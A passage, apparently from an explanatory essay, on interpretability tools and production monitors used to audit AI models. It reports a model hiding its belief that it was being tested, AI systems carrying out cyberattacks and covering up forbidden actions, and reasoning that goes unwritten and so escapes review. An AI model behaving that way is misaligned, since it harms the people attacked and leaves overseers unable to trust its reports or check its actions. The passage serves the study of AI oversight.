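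Agents with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods, as Skaer checked the dense bodies with a second microscope. These checks support those findings without relying on the planted tests, but they can't show how many other behaviors the tool missed.

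Demand for these tools is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

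Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Using them as an extra check seems reasonable, since an extra monitor is worth having if it catches some problems that other checks miss and doesn't raise too many false alarms. To rely on it as the main defense, developers would need to know how often it misses behaviors that nobody planted. They can't yet estimate that from models with planted behaviors, because the miss rate depends so heavily on how those models were built.
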